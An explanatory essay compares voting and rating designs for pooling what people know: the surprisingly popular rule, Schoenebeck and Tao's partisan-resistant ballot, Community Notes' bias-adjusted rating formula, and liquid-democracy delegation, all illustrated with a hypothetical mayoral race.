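*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes an experiment in which most people said yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg. The minority who said no probably knew that, but a majority vote gave their knowledge no extra weight.

Prelec and colleagues asked each person to answer a yes-or-no question and to predict the percentage of other people who would say yes. They then chose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that got more votes than people had predicted. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know both percentages but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. Philadelphia is not the capital, so only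 60% say yes, which is lower than predicted. The correct answer, "no", is therefore more popular than predicted.

Across 490 questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The gain was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted fairly even splits. For a $100,000 artwork, a typical art professional had a 30% chance of placing the price above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule corrected for this by cutting the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

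A town could make the same mistake about a well-known candidate. Suppose Brandt is more familiar than Hale, so only 45% of voters receive private evidence favouring Hale when Hale is better, and 30% do when Brandt is better. Voters consider the two cases equally likely. Brandt wins an honest vote in both. On average, voters predict that about 38% will favour Hale, so 45% is surprisingly high and 30% surprisingly low, and the rule picks the better candidate each time. But the rule doesn't protect against false evidence, and Prelec and colleagues warn that the answer that best fits misleading evidence may be wrong.

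The participants in these experiments didn't care which answer won. Now suppose Hale is better, but 10% of the town are Brandt partisans, who vote for Brandt and predict that everyone else will vote for Hale. Hale gets 40.5% of the vote. If the honest voters predict as though everyone were honest, the average prediction for Hale rises to about 44%, more than the actual vote, so Brandt becomes the surprisingly popular candidate. Even 7% partisans would be enough to cause this. Prelec and colleagues foresaw this kind of manipulation and suggested a scoring system that rewards honest answers the most. In an election, the reward would have to outweigh each partisan's stake in the result.

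### A ballot that exaggerates on partisans' behalf

Schoenebeck and Tao (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, adapted the idea for voters who care who wins and receive no payment. Their running example is a university department deciding whether to hire someone. In the mayoral election, the procedure would work as follows:

1. Each voter ticks one of four statements: "I want Hale, whatever others know", "I want Brandt, whatever others know", "What I have learned makes me more inclined towards Hale than before", or the same for Brandt.
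2. Officials count the first and third statements as reports for Hale, and the second and fourth as reports for Brandt.
3. Voters who ticked the third or fourth statement also predict what percentage of the town's reports will be for Hale. Officials enter a prediction of 0% for each committed Hale supporter and 100% for each committed Brandt supporter.
4. If more than half the town ticked the first statement, Hale wins. If more than half ticked the second, Brandt wins.
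5. Otherwise, officials find the median prediction. Hale wins if the actual percentage of reports for Hale is higher than the median, and Brandt wins if it is not.

The third and fourth statements record changes in a voter's opinion. Someone who once gave Hale a 10% chance of being the better candidate and now gives 30% would still choose Brandt, but should tick the third statement. The count then reflects the new evidence without the earlier opinion.

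Step 3 removes the partisans' reason to lie. A Hale supporter trying to manipulate the result would predict 0%, because a lower prediction makes any given number of reports for Hale more surprising, and officials have already entered that figure for them.

Suppose 25% of a town is committed to Hale, 35% is committed to Brandt and 40% is unaligned, with the same signals as before. An unaligned voter whose signal favours Hale thinks Hale has a 60% chance of being better, so they expect 39% of unaligned voters to have the same signal. Adding Hale's committed supporters, they predict that 25 + 0.4 × 39 = 40.6% of the whole town will favour Hale. The same calculation gives a prediction of 39.6% for an unaligned voter whose signal favours Brandt.

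| | Hale is better | Brandt is better |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned voters with a signal for Hale | 45% | 30% |
| Reports for Hale in the whole town | 43% | 37% |
| Median prediction | 40.6% | 39.6% |
| Winner | Hale | Brandt |

Each honest prediction is a weighted average of the two possible results, 43% and 37%, so it lies between them, and the true percentage always falls outside the range of predictions. Brandt would win an ordinary count of the same reports in both columns, even though 65% of the town would want Hale if they knew Hale was better.

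The median is essential here. Officials enter 0% for a quarter of the town and 100% for over a third of it, so the mean prediction is about 51%, and using it would make Hale lose in both cases. The median falls among the unaligned voters as long as neither party's supporters make up half the town.

### In what sense honesty is safe

Schoenebeck and Tao prove that honest reporting is an approximate equilibrium even when voters can form coalitions. No group can change its reports so that none of its members loses and at least one gains more than a tiny amount ε. The argument considers who might join such a group:

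- Unaligned voters already get the candidate they want almost every time, so any change that matters makes them worse off.
- Supporters of Hale and supporters of Brandt can't both gain from the same change.
- A group made up only of one party's supporters can't improve on what officials have already entered for them.

If everyone is honest, the chance of electing the wrong candidate is at most 2exp(−2c²N), where N is the number of unaligned voters. The two possible shares of signals for Hale and the two honest predictions of that share give four values, and c is a third of the smallest gap between any two of them. ε shrinks at the same exponential rate. In the example, the four values are 30%, 36.6%, 39% and 45%, so c is 0.8 percentage points, and the bound guarantees 99% accuracy only from about 100,000 voters. The bound is cautious, since a direct calculation gives about 99% with 1,001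 voters.

Han and colleagues showed that ordinary majority voting also has arrangements that resist coalitions, but unaligned voters must work out how often to vote against their own evidence. Schoenebeck and Tao's voters only have to report their evidence and make a prediction. In the published version, Schoenebeck and Tao stress that officials don't need to know how often signals favour each candidate, but voters need to know this and the size of each camp. If the unaligned voters believed that Hale had 28% committed supporters and Brandt 32%, instead of 25% and 35%, those with a signal for Hale would predict that Hale would get 43.6% of the reports. Hale would then lose even as the better candidate, because Hale's actual share of 43% would fall short of that prediction.

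A better-designed ballot can't remove this requirement. Schoenebeck and Tao describe a town where one voter in six has conclusive evidence that a candidate is good if that is true, and nobody has such evidence if the candidate is bad. Either all the voters are unaligned or a third of them are the candidate's partisans, and nobody knows which. If the candidate is bad and the partisans exist, they can all pose as unaligned voters, and half of them can claim to have the evidence. A sixth of the town then reports good news, much as it would in an unaligned town with a good candidate. Any rule that works in the unaligned town will therefore elect the bad candidate in this case more than 86% of the time.

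Schoenebeck and Tao conclude that when the size of the camps is uncertain, no rule that ignores who cast which ballot can always be highly accurate and leave coalitions almost nothing to gain. Their proof assumes that voters with the same aims and evidence act alike. Secret-ballot elections must use such a rule, so the result applies directly to them.

Their procedure also handles only two candidates, though it can be adapted to a supermajority rule by replacing the median with a different rank.

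### Ratings that subtract the rater's politics

Community Notes, on the social network X, takes the opposite approach to the secret ballot and studies each person's record. Contributors write short notes correcting misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula that the software uses to model each rating:

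rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous rater u is, and iₙ is how helpful note n is. The last term multiplies the rater's leaning fᵤ by the note's leaning fₙ, so it is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The software finds the values that best reproduce millions of past ratings, with a penalty that keeps them small, so raters don't have to declare a leaning. X publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

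Suppose three notes correct the newspaper's story about the audit. Raters on Hale's side have a leaning of +1 and raters on Brandt's side have a leaning of −1. All of them have average generosity, and μ = 0.17.

| Ratings from Hale's side | Ratings from Brandt's side | Plain average | Note's helpfulness iₙ | Note's leaning fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900, all helpful | 100, all not helpful | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
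| 500, of which 70% helpful | 500, of which 70% helpful | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 1,000, all helpful | None | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

Only the second note qualifies, although it has the lowest plain average. In the last row, we can't tell from the ratings whether the note is good or just one-sided. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on leaning, so the software attributes five sixths of the unexplained approval to leaning. More praise from Hale's side can't raise the note's score above 0.14.

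The penalty also works against notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it in effect adds about nine neutral ratings to every note. A note whose ratings average 0.5 above what the rest of the formula predicts therefore needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

### How accurate the notes are

Published notes seem reliable. Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But X publishes only about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared, and Meta's similar system publishes about 6%. We can't tell from these rates alone how many good notes the software misses.

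Truong and colleagues estimated how often the Community Notes software makes mistakes by simulating raters whose true leanings they knew. When every rater rated every note, the software missed only 1.3% of helpful notes, and 7% of the notes it published were unhelpful. With ratings as sparse as X's, it missed at least 30 to 40% of helpful notes, even without polarisation or dishonest raters. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of those published fell short of the standard for helpfulness. The simulated raters were built to follow the software's formula, so real people, whose politics don't fit on a single scale, may be harder to model.

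Strategic raters are a more serious problem. In the same simulations, raters who marked down helpful notes from one side could block nearly all of those notes once they made up 5 to 20% of raters, depending on how polarised the others were. Notes from the other side were hardly affected. X drops raters whose ratings too often contradict the final verdicts, but this check failed once there were enough dishonest raters to change the verdicts.

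Raters can also push bad notes through by faking agreement between camps. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes team, found that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. None of the notes that X already considered clearly unhelpful could be lifted this way. The calculation covers only the formula, without X's other safeguards, and assumes that no other raters respond. In response, X now also calculates a score from ratings it requested from contributors, because partisans can't choose which notes X asks them to rate. It blocks a note when this score differs too much from the overall one.

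The formula also has a flaw that doesn't depend on manipulation. Laprevotte shows that a mildly approving rating can pull a note below the threshold, because the score behaves like an average. He proposes publishing a note when its support is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of several notes X has already published. Applied to 857,256 past notes, this rule would have added 35,945 published notes. Sampled raters graded these additions about as highly as the notes that only X's method published.

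### Why elections can't copy Community Notes

To estimate a voter's leaning, officials would have to link that person's name to their ratings of many candidates over many years, which the secret ballot is designed to prevent.

The formula also gives people unequal weight. In the first row of the table, 100 raters on Brandt's side count as much as 900 on Hale's side. This does no harm when the question is whether a note is fair to both sides, but it conflicts with equal votes. Suppose 700 voters in Hale's party rate Hale 1 and Brandt 0.5, while 300 voters in Brandt's party honestly rate Hale 0.6 and Brandt 1. Adjusting for leaning amounts to averaging the two parties' averages, so Hale wins by 0.8 to 0.75. If Brandt's party instead gives Hale 0, Brandt wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Hale would still win under a plain mean, by 0.7 to 0.65, so in this case the adjustment makes a minority's exaggeration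 more powerful. If Hale's party responds by giving Brandt 0, the candidates tie at 0.5 under the adjustment.

X can leave a disputed note unpublished, but a town has to elect a mayor even when voters disagree. Adjusting for party also removes some of voters' interests along with their prejudice, because party leanings partly reflect what voters stand to gain or lose. The informed-majority standard counts those interests in full.

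### Handing your vote to someone who knows more

Delegation lets uninformed voters use other people's knowledge without a formula. Under liquid democracy, each person either votes or passes their vote to another voter of their choice, who casts both. In *Information Aggregation with Delegation of Votes*, Dhillon, Kotsialou and colleagues (2023) study elections with partisans and unaligned voters who vary in how much they know. They prove that, in groups of any size, the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as accurate as the best one without it.

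Their clearest example has nine voters: three partisans of one candidate, one partisan of the other, one unaligned expert who knows for certain who is better, and four unaligned voters who know less. For the expert to decide the result without delegation, two of the four must vote against the larger party and the other two must abstain, and they have no obvious way to agree on who does which. With delegation, all four can give their votes to the expert. Because the expert is always right, delegating can't hurt, so none of them has to guess what the others will do.

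Delegating too many votes to a fallible expert wastes what the other voters know. Suppose that, of nine unaligned voters, one is right 70% of the time and the other eight are right 60% of the time. The ideal weight for a voter who is right with probability q is proportional to log(q/(1 − q)), so the expert should have about twice the weight of each other voter.

| Who holds the votes | Group is right |
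|---|---|
| Everyone votes for themselves | 75.7% |
| One person delegates to the expert | 75.9% |
| The expert holds three votes, and three others hold two each | 72.0% |
| Everyone delegates to the expert | 70.0% |

The best arrangement gains 0.2 points, and the worst in the table loses almost six. The first arrangement isn't an equilibrium when people can delegate, because any less informed voter could raise the group's accuracy by delegating to the expert. The other three are equilibria. In the last two, a few people already hold most of the votes, so nobody can improve the result alone. Even having everybody delegate to one of the less informed voters is an equilibrium. In a laboratory experiment that Dhillon and colleagues describe, people delegated too much and did worse than under simple majority voting. In Germany's Pirate Party, which used liquid democracy, a few celebrities collected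 large numbers of votes.

### When partisans spoil delegation

In practice, voters can't be sure who is unaligned, so some will delegate to partisans by mistake. Dhillon and colleagues prove that the best equilibrium with delegation does at least as well as the best one without it. In their example, each possible delegate is equally likely to favour either party, so mistaken delegations favour neither party on average.

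This changes when one party is larger. In the town with 35% partisans of Brandt, 25% partisans of Hale, 12% informed unaligned voters and 28% uninformed ones, suppose the uninformed could identify the informed and delegate their votes to them. Hale would then win 65–35 when better, and Brandt would win 75–25 when better. If the uninformed instead chose delegates at random from the other 72% of the town, Hale would win by only 51.4 to 48.6 when better, the same result as if the uninformed had abstained. If Brandt's partisans attracted delegations at more than about 1.2 times the rate of everyone else, Brandt would win even when Hale was better.

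Uninformed voters could do much better by using their own votes to offset the partisan gap. They would need to know the size of each party, but not who belongs to it. Delegation is therefore most useful in a small committee whose members know one another well, and least useful in a large electorate where the most visible potential delegates are party activists.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it needs to know | What it assumes about motives | Use with real stakes |
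|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular answer | Voters can predict how others will answer | Nobody cares which answer wins | Quizzes and expert judgments, with nothing riding on the answer |
| Schoenebeck and Tao's ballot | Voters know the size of each camp and how often signals favour each candidate | Partisans may scheme, alone or together | None reported by its designers |
| Community Notes | Each rater's past ratings | Ratings reveal leanings, and organised raters are few | Used worldwide on X since 2022 |
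| Delegation | Voters can tell who is informed and unaligned | Delegates share the voter's aims | Some political parties, and American mutual funds whose investors can vote or leave it to managers |

Schoenebeck and Tao's ballot has the strongest guarantee against partisans, but there is no record of its use. Community Notes has been used for years, though Laprevotte points out that there is no formal account of what its method guarantees. Because the two rely on different information, experience with Community Notes can't replace a trial of the ballot.

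Schoenebeck and Tao suggest trying their ballot on groups choosing a film, then asking people how much they enjoyed it. A film club has few committed partisans, so this would mainly test whether people can fill in the ballot, not whether they can manipulate it. Their example of a hiring committee would be a harder test, because its members have a stake in the result and often know roughly how many colleagues have already made up their minds.
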